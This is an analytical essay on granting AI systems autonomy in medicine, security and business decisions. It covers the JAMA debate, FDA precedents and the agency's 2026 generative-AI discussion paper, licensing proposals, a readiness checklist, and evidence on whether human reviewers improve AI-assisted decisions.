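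Neither reply supplies the missing evidence. Getting it would take a trial that randomly assigns patients to AI alone, a doctor alone or a doctor with AI, and then counts treatment failures, hospital admissions and deaths. Emanuel told Southwick that such testing is rare because nobody has settled how to regulate autonomous AI, who is liable for it or how to pay for it. There are a few partial exceptions, including a trial of AI that adjusts insulin doses. But until there are results from larger trials, there is much more evidence that AI makes better decisions than that it makes patients healthier.

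### Physical tasks and financial interests

Robots cannot yet perform surgery, deliver babies or carry out colonoscopies on their own, and Medical Economics notes that many cognitive tasks are tied to such procedures. This limits the scope of the *JAMA* argument, which covers only cognitive tasks, but does not refute it. The oncologist Vinay Prasad imagines AI working with a local nurse who visits patients at home, and he doubts that the human side of cancer care always requires an oncologist. However, a doctor who presses on a painful abdomen learns something that a text chat would miss. A nurse could do this and report to the AI, but none of the three studies above tested that arrangement.

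Two of the four *JAMA* authors could profit if readers believe them. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI, which makes o3. Prasad replies that most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend. He says he would welcome a rebuttal by someone without a conflict of interest, provided the journal required the same of everyone.

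Widespread conflicts of interest are a reason to check claims against the original research. The *JAMA* piece used the lower of two available scores for the internists, but using the higher one does not change the direction of the result. The o3 study came mainly from academic physicians and researchers in Boston, whereas Google and Microsoft tested their own systems, although Microsoft's developers did not see the 56 newest cases until they had finalized their methods.

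### When a person is too slow

Some security decisions must be made faster than a person can make them, so AI does not have to be more accurate than a person to do better. A missile that travels at 300 meters a second and appears on radar 15 kilometers away will arrive in 50 seconds. In that time, an operator would have to notice it, rule out a friendly aircraft and give the order to fire, perhaps while other missiles are approaching.

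Speed can justify delegation even to a system whose alarms are usually false. Suppose security software flags 100 laptops as infected when only 30 are. Isolating a healthy laptop wastes one hour of work. If an infected laptop stays connected until an analyst checks it, the infection spreads and takes ten hours to clean up. The company loses 70 hours if the software isolates all 100 laptops at once, and 300 if it waits for the analyst.

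In general, let *p* be the share of alarms that are real, *D* the damage that immediate action prevents and *F* the cost of acting on a false alarm. Delegation is better if

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

This assumes that the analyst never makes a mistake and that immediate action prevents all of the damage. The result also depends heavily on how much harm a false alarm does. If the same software could disconnect a whole hospital, with *F* at 1,000 hours and *D* at 2,000, the left side would be 600 and the right side 700, so the hospital should wait for the analyst.

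The speed argument justifies delegation only for as long as a person would be too slow. Security software could isolate a laptop immediately, for example, and an analyst could reconnect it within the hour. But nobody can undo the damage once an interceptor has hit an airliner. A fixed rule can also react at least as fast as an AI system, so the reason to prefer AI is that it may be better at distinguishing real attacks from false alarms. That is a claim about accuracy, and it needs its own evidence.

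### Consistency in business decisions

Companies make many similar decisions, such as how much to charge for insurance or whether to grant a refund. Two managers may decide the same case differently, and one manager may decide it differently on a busy day. Software that applies one policy to every case can remove much of this variation.

Suppose the right price for an insurance policy is $1,000. A group of managers quotes that price on average, but each quote is typically $200 too high or too low. A program always quotes $900, which is $100 too low. Statisticians often measure error by averaging the squares of the misses, and by that measure the program does better, with an error of 10,000 compared with 40,000 for the managers.

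On 10,000 policies the program would lose the company $1 million. The managers' errors would also lose money rather than cancel out, because customers tend to accept quotes that are too low and refuse those that are too high. The program's error is also easier to fix. Once it shows up in the accounts, the company can add $100 to every quote, but no single correction would work for managers who err in different directions.

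Current language models may answer differently when someone rewords the same request, so a company would have to test a model's consistency before relying on it. Consistency also matters little for decisions that a company makes only once, such as whether to close a particular factory.

### The cost of withholding AI

Requiring human approval also harms people when AI would have done better or when no person is available. Emanuel and Baker-Butler, replying in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, cite research estimating that doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. They add that 15% to 35% of older people living outside institutions are prescribed drugs that are inappropriate for them under geriatric guidelines. They compare keeping a doctor involved to letting people drive cars with automatic safety features, which they say still kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars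 would.

These figures show how much room there is for improvement, but not how much AI would achieve, since it would prevent some of those 12 million errors and make others of its own. The comparison with driving also makes the case for medical AI look stronger than it is, because crashes are easy to count and their causes are often clear within days, while a missed diagnosis may take years to surface. Emanuel himself told Southwick that nobody knows exactly how often doctors get a diagnosis wrong.

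The case is stronger where the alternative to AI is a long wait or no care at all. Brodeur and colleagues describe a worsening shortage of primary care physicians in almost every country. Suppose 1,000 people in a rural district need care. Its doctors can see 800 of them and make a harmful mistake in 5% of cases, which harms 40 people. The other 200 wait too long or never get an appointment, and 60 of them come to harm. An AI system that makes harmful mistakes in 8% of cases is worse than the doctors, but if it treated all 1,000 people, it would harm 80, compared with 100 now.

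The district could do better still by keeping its doctors for the 800 and using AI for the other 200. This split would harm 56 patients. A shortage of doctors is therefore a good reason to let AI treat people who would otherwise go without care, but not to replace available doctors who are more accurate. The split would create the two tiers that Wachter describes, which some people may find unfair. Banning the lower tier, however, would leave those 200 patients worse off unless the district found them a doctor.

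## The case for granting autonomy step by step

A third group thinks readiness to decide alone should be judged for one system doing one task under stated conditions, rather than for AI as a whole. One such task is renewing a blood-pressure drug for adults with steady readings and recent blood tests. The system would start at A1 or A2, move up to A3 for that task once the evidence supported it, and move back down if its performance fell.

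People who favor granting autonomy step by step can agree with Emanuel and his co-authors that some tasks may not need a doctor's approval, and with the AMA that many still do. They still have to decide what counts as evidence, who judges it and how large each step should be.

### Two precedents

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, the first device that could give a screening result without a clinician interpreting it. It checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph both eyes, and the software gives one of two results: see an eye specialist, or be retested in 12 months.

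Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company behind the test, published the main trial with colleagues in 2018. They enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at 10 primary care sites. Clinic staff who had never photographed eyes took the pictures after four hours of training. Specialists at a reading center graded a more detailed set of images of the same eyes. Among the 819 patients with complete results, the software flagged 87.2% of those who had more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of those who did not (its specificity). The researchers had set minimums of 85% and 82.5% in advance.

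If 100 out of 1,000 patients had the disease, a test with those rates would miss about 13 of them and send about 84 healthy people to a specialist. Those errors are tolerable partly because the disease usually develops slowly, so next year's test may catch what this year's missed. The FDA also kept the test's permitted use narrow. It is not for pregnant patients or people who already have trouble seeing, and it does not detect other eye diseases such as glaucoma. The company accepted liability for the test's performance and took out malpractice insurance, so a family doctor with no training in reading these photographs would not be responsible for the software's reading.

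The second precedent concerns basal insulin, a long-acting form that many people with type 2 diabetes take once a day. Doctors usually start with a low dose and raise it in small steps, but patients often have to wait until their next appointment for an increase. In a randomized trial published in 2023, Nayak, Vakili and colleagues gave 16 patients a voice assistant that asked for their blood sugar readings and told them how to adjust the dose. Another 16 received ordinary care. The median time to reach the best dose was 15 days with the assistant and more than 56 days with ordinary care, where most patients had still not reached it when the trial ended after eight weeks. Blood sugar was under control in 13 of the 16 patients with the assistant and in 4 of the 16 who received ordinary care.

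The trial had only 32 patients, too few to detect an uncommon danger. It also does not show that software has better judgment than doctors, since the assistant followed a set protocol. The assistant probably did better because it could check in with patients far more often than a clinic does.

Sharif Vakili now runs UpDoc, whose diabetes system the FDA cleared in December 2025. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a language model talks with the patient, a fixed protocol governs the treatment, and a clinician supervises. A government spokesperson has since told MedTech Dive that the FDA has authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that uses generative AI, software that composes its own answers. The two accounts conflict unless the agency doesn't count a device as generative AI when its medical decisions come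 from fixed rules.

In both precedents, developers made the task small enough to test thoroughly. The eye test has two possible answers, and an insulin protocol has a few rules that a doctor can read in a minute. Nobody can list all the inputs and outputs of a system that talks with patients about any symptom they mention, so passing a trial on one set of cases is weaker evidence of how it will handle the next one.

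### Licensing AI like a clinician

Medical boards have long faced a similar problem with people. No examiner can watch a young doctor treat every illness, so boards test a sample of knowledge, require years of supervised work and then rely on the doctor's ability to handle new cases. Bressman and colleagues (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, proposed licensing clinical AI in a similar way, and Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel followed with their own proposal in *JAMA* in 2026. The stages would be roughly these:

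1. The system passes an examination of its medical knowledge and reasoning.
2. It works under supervision in real clinics, as a resident does.
3. It receives a license for a defined scope of practice.
4. It has to renew the license by showing that it still performs well.
5. Regulators can restrict or revoke the license if it does harm.

Wachter and Emanuel wrote this proposal together even though Emanuel thinks AI alone will soon provide better care than doctors who use AI, and Wachter disagrees. Licensing gives them a way to find out. Systems will move quickly through supervised practice and receive broad licenses if Emanuel is right, but many will stay under supervision if Wachter is.

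The examination is probably the weakest stage. Exams work for doctors partly because people who have one ability tend to have related ones, so a student who understands how drugs interact can usually also tell that a patient is confused. A language model may answer the hardest exam question correctly and fail an easier one that someone has reworded. Supervised practice should therefore count for more. Software has an advantage there because it could handle more cases in a month than a resident does in years, but that experience counts only if somebody reviews the cases attentively.

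Renewal would also have to work differently, because a developer can replace the model inside a product overnight, while a doctor changes slowly between renewals. A renewal date every few years would mean little unless major changes also triggered a new test.

It is unclear who should issue such licenses. In the United States, the FDA authorizes medical devices and the states license the people who practice medicine, so an AI practitioner could fall under either or both. The Cicero Institute, a think tank that generally favors lighter regulation, has drafted a model bill for states that want to authorize medical AI. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline doctors, has called for stricter standards. Both groups could accept the same five stages and still disagree about how much evidence to require at each. If states set different requirements, developers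 would have a reason to start in the most lenient state, and a fault that its examiners missed could reach patients in any other state that recognized the license.

### The FDA's two axes

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that borrows from the licensing idea. The paper summarizes two recent studies as finding generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device rules to evaluate effectively, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. On its web page for the paper, the FDA stresses that the document is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes.

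The paper begins with a way of grading risk along two axes. One is how independently the software acts, and it has four positions, which Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists:

- information that does not direct anyone, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease;
- information that directs an action, such as strongly worded advice to seek emergency care;
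- action under a clinician's supervision;
- fully autonomous action.

The other axis is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The agency wants both axes because risk can differ even with the same supervision. Software that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat, for example, carries less risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Software that only provides information can also rank high. Innolitics explains that advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the grid, while advice on adjusting basal insulin or on whether chest pain needs a trip to the emergency room ranks high.

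*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to the standard method for managing medical device risks, which considers how likely and how severe a harm would be. Greater independence makes harm more likely because fewer people can stop a wrong output.

The four positions roughly match the levels from A0 upward, except when software talks directly to patients. A recommendation to a doctor to raise an insulin dose is A1, since the doctor still decides. If the same recommendation goes to a patient who cannot judge it, the arrangement is effectively A3, because no clinician checks the recommendation before it takes effect. For this reason, the FDA is considering a higher risk rating for software that patients use themselves. It also notes that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make a directive answer less directive, and that a conversation may start with general information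 and drift into telling the patient what to do. It would therefore assess whole conversations as well as single answers.

A cautious system can still be unsafe. One that sends everyone with a headache to the emergency room will miss few brain hemorrhages, but it will fill the waiting room and delay care for people who are seriously ill. The agency would count both missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals as errors.

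The grid is still too vague for a developer to know what to do. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA has not specified how much evidence each region of the grid would require, or how the regions relate to its three existing classes of device. The FDA also has not clarified which software counts as a medical device. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It warns that if a small difference in classification brings a much heavier burden, companies will design products to get the lighter classification instead of making them safer. That is a fair concern about any system of steps, including the five-level scale. Requirements that rise gradually with risk would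 help, but a regulator would still have to decide whether the software may act alone.

### Ten things to test

The FDA's counterpart to a medical exam is "benchmarking", running the device through large numbers of test cases without involving patients. The agency would test the finished product, with its instructions and safeguards in place, because the same underlying model can behave differently in two products. Testers would choose from ten elements based on the device's use and risk. The table draws on the list in Innolitics.

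| Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|
| Recognizing danger | Whether the device notices an emergency in time, without false reassurance or needless alarm |
| Staying within scope | Whether users can trick or pressure it into tasks it is not meant to do, and whether it refuses tasks it should do |
| Knowing its limits | Whether it sounds confident when the evidence is disputed or out of date |
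| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, patients with special needs |
| Gathering information | Whether it asks the right follow-up questions or settles on a diagnosis too early |
| Working with numbers | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, readings that cannot be right |
| Communication | Whether patients understand it, and whether it pushes them or invites too much trust |
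| Robustness | Whether it gives the same answer when someone repeats or rewords a question |
| Performance across groups | Differences by demographic group, dialect, accent or reading level |
| Acting as an agent | Whether it plans safely, notices when a tool has failed, and checks with a person before doing something irreversible |

Only some of these elements resemble a medical exam. Those on scope, limits and irreversible actions matter most for moving from A2 to A3, because they test whether a system stops and refers the case when it should. A device could have excellent clinical knowledge and still be unfit to act alone if it never reported uncertainty.

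The FDA wants the answers graded by someone independent of both the company selling the device and the developer of the underlying model. It is open to using another language model as the grader if that model meets the same standard. Innolitics has long argued for model graders, suggesting that people might grade 1,000 reports by hand to train a model that then grades the rest. This would make testing much cheaper, but a grader from an independent company may still make the same errors as the device, so people would need to keep checking a sample of the grades.

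A model may have seen the questions in a public test set during training, or the questions may have become too easy to tell good systems from better ones. The FDA is considering whether qualified outside organizations could maintain test data and run parts of the assessment, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Private questions would be harder to train on, and a shared test would let the FDA compare products directly.

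### From test cases to patients

After benchmarking would come "clinical confirmation", the rough equivalent of supervised practice. The paper describes five kinds, in order of increasing rigor and exposure of patients:

1. Researchers run the device on records of real patients and examine its answers.
2. The device works alongside a live clinic in "shadow deployment", but nobody uses its answers for care.
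3. Trained actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge the device's work on real cases.
5. Researchers study the device prospectively in patients, sometimes in a randomized trial.

Google's AMIE system clearly beat doctors in the study with actors, which was of the third kind, but roughly tied with them on diagnosis in the study at the Boston clinic, which was of the fifth kind. A regulator who relied only on the third kind would have had too favorable a view of AMIE.

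Shadow deployment is attractive because it tests software on real cases without putting patients at risk. A hospital could let software write prescription renewals for three months, send none of them, and compare them with what its doctors did. But because the software's renewals are never sent, the hospital can't learn how patients would respond to them. When the software and the doctor disagree, it may also be unclear which was right, because only the doctor's choice was carried out.

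The FDA does not expect to require a prospective study for every device. That seems sensible for many low-risk uses. But for a device that would act alone in serious cases, skipping the study would leave out evidence of whether patients end up healthier, which Sumant Ranji found missing from most AI research.

The standard of comparison could matter as much as the type of study. For questions with no single right answer, the paper suggests comparing the device with either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the median practicing clinician. The panel is usually the harder test because its members can correct each other's mistakes, so a device could match the median clinician and still fall short of the panel. The median clinician seems the better standard if the device would replace an ordinary appointment, and the panel if it would replace a specialist team.

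### Less proof before launch, more monitoring after

The most contentious idea in the paper, which the FDA is considering, is to accept more uncertainty about a device before it goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. The FDA describes three forms of monitoring: the company could repeat the original benchmarks at intervals, clinicians could review a sample of real conversations, and software could watch for "drift", a gradual decline in performance as patients, data or the underlying model change.

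Innolitics has lobbied for this trade since 2024 and sells services to companies that would benefit, but its argument deserves an answer. A study before launch tests one version of a product on one group of patients, often months before anyone buys it, and the cost can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring continues for as long as the product is in use and can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. It especially suits generative AI, because another company may update the model inside a device without asking the manufacturer.

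The cost is that patients encounter the faults first. Suppose reviewers read a random share *s* of cases and recognize a particular fault with probability *d* when they see it. The average number of patients the fault will have affected by the time a reviewer first catches it is

1 / (*s* × *d*)

If reviewers read 1% of cases and recognize the fault 80% of the time, it will affect 125 patients on average before they catch it. The number is the same for rare and common faults, though a rare fault takes longer to reach it. Reading 10% of cases would reduce it to about 13. Getting a useful product to people sooner might justify 125 cases of poor advice about a rash, but 13 mistakes would be far too many for clot-dissolving drugs, which can cause fatal bleeding in the wrong patient. Early release therefore makes sense in the low-risk part of the grid but very little sense in the high-risk part,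 where the FDA should insist on strong evidence first.

The calculation also assumes that someone reviews the results and acts on them. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but in her experience they don't always do so. A regulator may find it harder to withdraw a product that thousands of clinics depend on than to refuse one that nobody has used. For the trade to protect patients, the company and the FDA would need to agree in advance which results would lead to the device's suspension.

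The idea also has some precedent. Lenz notes that existing FDA guidance already allows data collected after launch to fill some gaps in the evidence, though the agency has been reluctant to rely on it in practice. She adds that the monitoring proposals may need new legal authority. A pilot program called TEMPO is testing the idea on a small scale by letting selected companies collect data from real use while exempt from the usual authorization before sale. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent.

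### What the comments asked for

The FDA had received more than 500 comments when RAPS's *GenAI* reported on them, and commenters gave conflicting advice. Healthcare provider groups want developers to answer for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because, they argue, developers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The AMA called for oversight proportionate to risk. The American College of Radiology asked for risk controls that depend on context and for monitoring in clinical use, Targeted News Service reported.

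The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to the word "competency" because a general label could imply human-like ability that a device lacks. It would rather test whether the device can do specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognizing when a patient needs a person. The case for granting autonomy step by step rests on a similar principle. A certificate of general competence in primary care would cover thousands of tasks when only a sample had been tested, while a certificate for renewing three drugs would cover only what had been tested. But a patient may raise anything in conversation, so even a narrow device needs a reliable way to recognize the requests it should pass on to a person.

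Similar disagreements followed an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reported that AdvaMed, the device makers' lobby, considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the radiologists wanted updated procedures. The agency may not settle the matter soon. According to Covington, the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance took years more.

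### A product sold at scale

Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior FDA official, objects to comparing AI agents with clinicians at all, arguing that an agent is a product sold at scale. The objection matters because licensing depends on features of human careers that products don't share.

Doctors have a strong reason to be careful because losing a license means losing their livelihood and reputation. That threat doesn't work on software, and the company that sells it may treat an occasional penalty as a routine business expense. A fault in a product can also recur across millions of visits, while a doctor's mistakes reach a few thousand patients a year at most. A medical board can suspend one bad doctor without closing the clinic, but suspending a popular product could leave many clinics unable to provide enough care on the same day.

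This objection doesn't refute the whole proposal. Examinations, supervised use and a limited scope are reasonable ways to test a product as well as a person. The FDA's version avoids much of the objection because the agency would still authorize a manufacturer's device and would borrow only the method of assessment from medical training. The objection applies more to state licenses that treated the software as the practitioner, because they could leave it unclear which company must fix a fault or recall the product.

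Most proposals expand the range of tasks as evidence accumulates, but Sharfstein's point also suggests that a regulator could limit the number of patients at each step. A system might start with 1,000 renewals a month, then move to 10,000, and expand further only if reviewers found no serious new fault. A mistake that every earlier test had missed would then affect hundreds of people rather than hundreds of thousands.

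### A checklist for readiness

These precedents and proposals, together with the objections to them, suggest seven conditions that a system should meet before it acts at A3:

1. People have written down the task, the cases it covers and the cases the system must refer.
2. The version in use has done at least as well as the realistic alternative, under conditions like those it will face. (For some patients, the realistic alternative is no care.)
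3. The system recognizes cases outside its limits, and a person is available to take them in time.
4. People can notice a failure, stop it, and reverse or contain the damage.
5. Someone other than the developer keeps checking the results, and thresholds agreed in advance trigger a new test or a halt.
6. A named person or organization has accepted the duty to explain errors and bear their consequences.
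7. The work can continue if the system has to stop.

A high score on one condition should not make up for failing another. For example, a well-supervised system that performs worse than the people it replaces is not ready. The amount of evidence needed for the second condition depends on how rare and how serious the errors are. The table applies the checklist to the retinopathy test and to two decisions from security and business.

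| Condition | Retinopathy test | Isolating one laptop during a cyberattack | Closing a factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written scope | Adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy | Office laptops, but no servers or medical equipment | Hard to write, since every closure differs |
| Tested against the alternative | In a trial at 10 sites | Possible with past alerts and staged attacks | Barely possible, with so few cases |
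| Referral | To an eye specialist | To an analyst, if one is on duty | To the directors, who have months |
| Recovery from errors | Good for false alarms, fair for missed disease | Good: an analyst can reconnect the laptop | Poor |
| Continued checking | Comparison with specialists' examinations | Quick for false alarms, slow for missed attacks | Takes years and may settle nothing |
| Accountability | The maker accepted liability | The company, or its supplier by contract | The board |
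| Work continues without it | Specialists examine patients | Analysts isolate laptops by hand | Directors decide |

Isolating a laptop meets the conditions well, but security adds a difficulty that medicine mostly lacks, because attackers study the software meant to detect them. A system that passed every test in January may fail in March because someone has found a way around it, so test results go out of date sooner. An attacker could also use the system's authority against its owner by faking signs of infection on the laptops of the people who would respond to the attack. The second condition should therefore include tests by people who are trying to fool the system, and the first should cap how many machines the system can isolate before an analyst has to approve more.

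The checklist is harder to satisfy for weapons. An army cannot stage a realistic war to test a weapon, an enemy will try to deceive it, and nobody can undo a strike on the wrong target. An automatic missile defense might still come close to meeting the checklist if it operated only over empty sea, because that limit would remove most of the ways it could kill the wrong people.

In business, the checklist works for decisions that recur often and whose results appear quickly. A retailer could let software grant refunds of up to $50, compare a random sample of its decisions with those of experienced staff, and raise the limit to $100 if they compared well. The checklist works badly for a factory closure, because a company cannot build up a record of success from a decision it makes once in ten years.

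Small monthly shifts of orders between plants could each pass the checklist, even if together they amounted to closing a plant. The written scope would have to limit the cumulative effect as well as each step, for instance by requiring a board vote before any plant lost more than a tenth of its orders in a year.

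## Whether a human reviewer makes AI decisions safer

Supporters of human approval expect a reviewer to catch the AI's mistakes. Emanuel and his co-authors, writing in *JAMA*, expect review to add more mistakes than it removes once the AI is better than the doctor. Either side could be right about a given task, because the result depends on how often the AI is wrong and how well the reviewer can tell its wrong outputs from its right ones.

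### When review reduces errors

Review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce, which means *e* × *c* must be greater than (1 − *e*) × *w*. Here *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer overturns. The table shows 1,000 cases with a reviewer who corrects 60% of the AI's errors and overturns 4% of its correct outputs.

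| AI's error rate | Errors before review | Corrected | Added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 120 | 32 | 112 |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 38 | 58 |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 40 | 44 |

A reviewer who is equally skilled in both cases cuts a 20% AI error rate to 11.2% but raises a 5% error rate to 5.8%. This reviewer lowers the error rate only when the AI's own error rate is above 6.25%.

The same condition requires *c* / *w* to exceed (1 − *e*) / *e*. If the AI errs in 20% of cases, the reviewer must be more than 4 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one. The ratio must exceed 19 if the AI errs in 5% of cases, and 99 if it errs in 1%. The reviewer in the table is 15 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one.

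How often reviewers catch errors and how often they overturn correct outputs would both change as the AI improved. Reviewers who trusted the system more would overturn fewer of its correct outputs, but they would probably also let through a larger share of its errors, and the remaining errors might be harder to spot. Testing the AI alone therefore can't show a hospital whether review helps.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. If a corrected error would have done harm *H* on average and an added one does harm *h*, review pays when

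*e* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *e*) × *w* × *h*

At the 5% error rate, the reviewer corrects 30 errors and adds 38, so review still reduces harm if the corrected errors are more than about 1.3 times as harmful as the added ones. Suppose the corrected errors are overdoses of a blood thinner that would each have led to ten days in the hospital, and the added errors are unnecessary blood tests that each take up one day of a patient's time. Review then saves patients 300 days and takes up 38. However, a simple dose limit in the software could have blocked some of the more obvious overdoses, and the reviewer deserves credit only for catching those the limit would have missed.

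### Experiments comparing people, AI and both

The *JAMA* piece relies on *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed the differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' *g*. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

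On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The results differed greatly depending on which was better. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54.

One set of experiments in the meta-analysis shows the split, because its AI was 73% accurate on two tasks and participants used the same interface for both. People identified birds with 81% accuracy on their own and 90% with the AI. The AI also raised their accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews, from 55% to 69%, but the AI alone would have done better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

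In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results bear on A2. But they are a poor guide to any particular hospital, because the participants included students and paid online workers as well as doctors, and the results varied far more than chance would explain. The experiments also measured only performance on a task, which leaves out a patient's claim to a person's attention.

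Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) did a similar analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and the researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage. Still, the two analyses found the same pattern in almost entirely different studies.

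Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that this view is too pessimistic. They re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that a typical participant had one session, about 30 cases, no practice and no information about which answers were right. Such a person can hardly learn in which cases the AI is unreliable. In studies that gave feedback, humans and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (effect size 0.12), and in studies without feedback they did worse (−0.17). The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with effect sizes of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without.

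Only 10 of the 74 papers describe studies that gave participants feedback, and none of those studies assigned it at random, so something else about them may explain the difference. If feedback does help, it would help more in some jobs than in others. A security analyst who isolates a laptop can learn the same day whether it was infected, but a doctor who renews a blood-pressure drug may never learn that it was the wrong one.

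### Clinicians working with AI

In 2025, Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that they found AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that clinician-AI teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. According to Medical Economics, the teams did no better overall than AI alone.

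If doctors working with AI are only as accurate as AI alone, requiring their approval takes time and money but does not reduce accuracy, and someone who values a human decision for other reasons could reasonably accept that. The argument in the *JAMA* piece depends on the stronger claim that the doctor makes the results worse. The general meta-analyses support that claim where AI is better than people, but the clinical evidence is less clear.

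Trials with language models show the same uncertainty. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases with or without access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. Many of the physicians with access evidently gained little from using it, even though it was better at the task than they were.

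Clinicians did better with a more collaborative design, which Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They customized the model to summarize where the clinician and the AI agreed and to critique both opinions. An earlier version of the paper, *From Tool to Teammate*, reports that clinicians scored 9.9 points higher than with their usual resources if they saw the AI's opinion first, and 6.8 points higher if they saw it second. But *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarizes both trials, reports that the teams did not clearly beat the AI alone.

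One exception is *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial in which students using a language model were more accurate than either students without it or the model alone. But there is little evidence overall. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies that compared clinicians with and without a language model. Only two had results on diagnostic accuracy that could be pooled, and the combined estimate was so uncertain that it is compatible with either a large benefit or a large harm.

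Written cases also remove one of the reviewer's main advantages, which is seeing the patient in person. The doctor reads the same page as the model, so the doctor can't notice, for example, that the patient is unsteady on her feet. These trials may therefore underestimate what a reviewer adds in a clinic where doctors have time to look at the patient.

### Deferring too much and too little

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output against one's own evidence, lowers *c*. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of them, three of the six pieces of advice contained planted errors.

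The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, and roughly 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether bad advice is worse than none. The flawed advice was also wrong half the time, a much higher error rate than a hospital would knowingly accept.

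Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, while inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

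Other reviewers give the AI too little weight, which raises *w* when the AI is right. One possible cause is dislike of algorithms. At a conference, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School presented an experiment in which the AI outperformed 78% of 227 radiologists on a standard measure of accuracy. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that AI assistance still did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, because they used its output less than they should have.

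Both mistakes appeared in one experiment published in November 2026. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. They told participants that the system was 96% accurate, then lowered its accuracy from 90% in the first ten cases to 60% in the next ten, 50% in the ten after that and 0% in the last ten.

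The AI was 90% accurate, but participants who had its help were right only 81% of the time. The AI's errors can explain at most 10 of the 19 percentage points of error among participants. In at least 9% of all cases, therefore, the participants were wrong when the AI was right.

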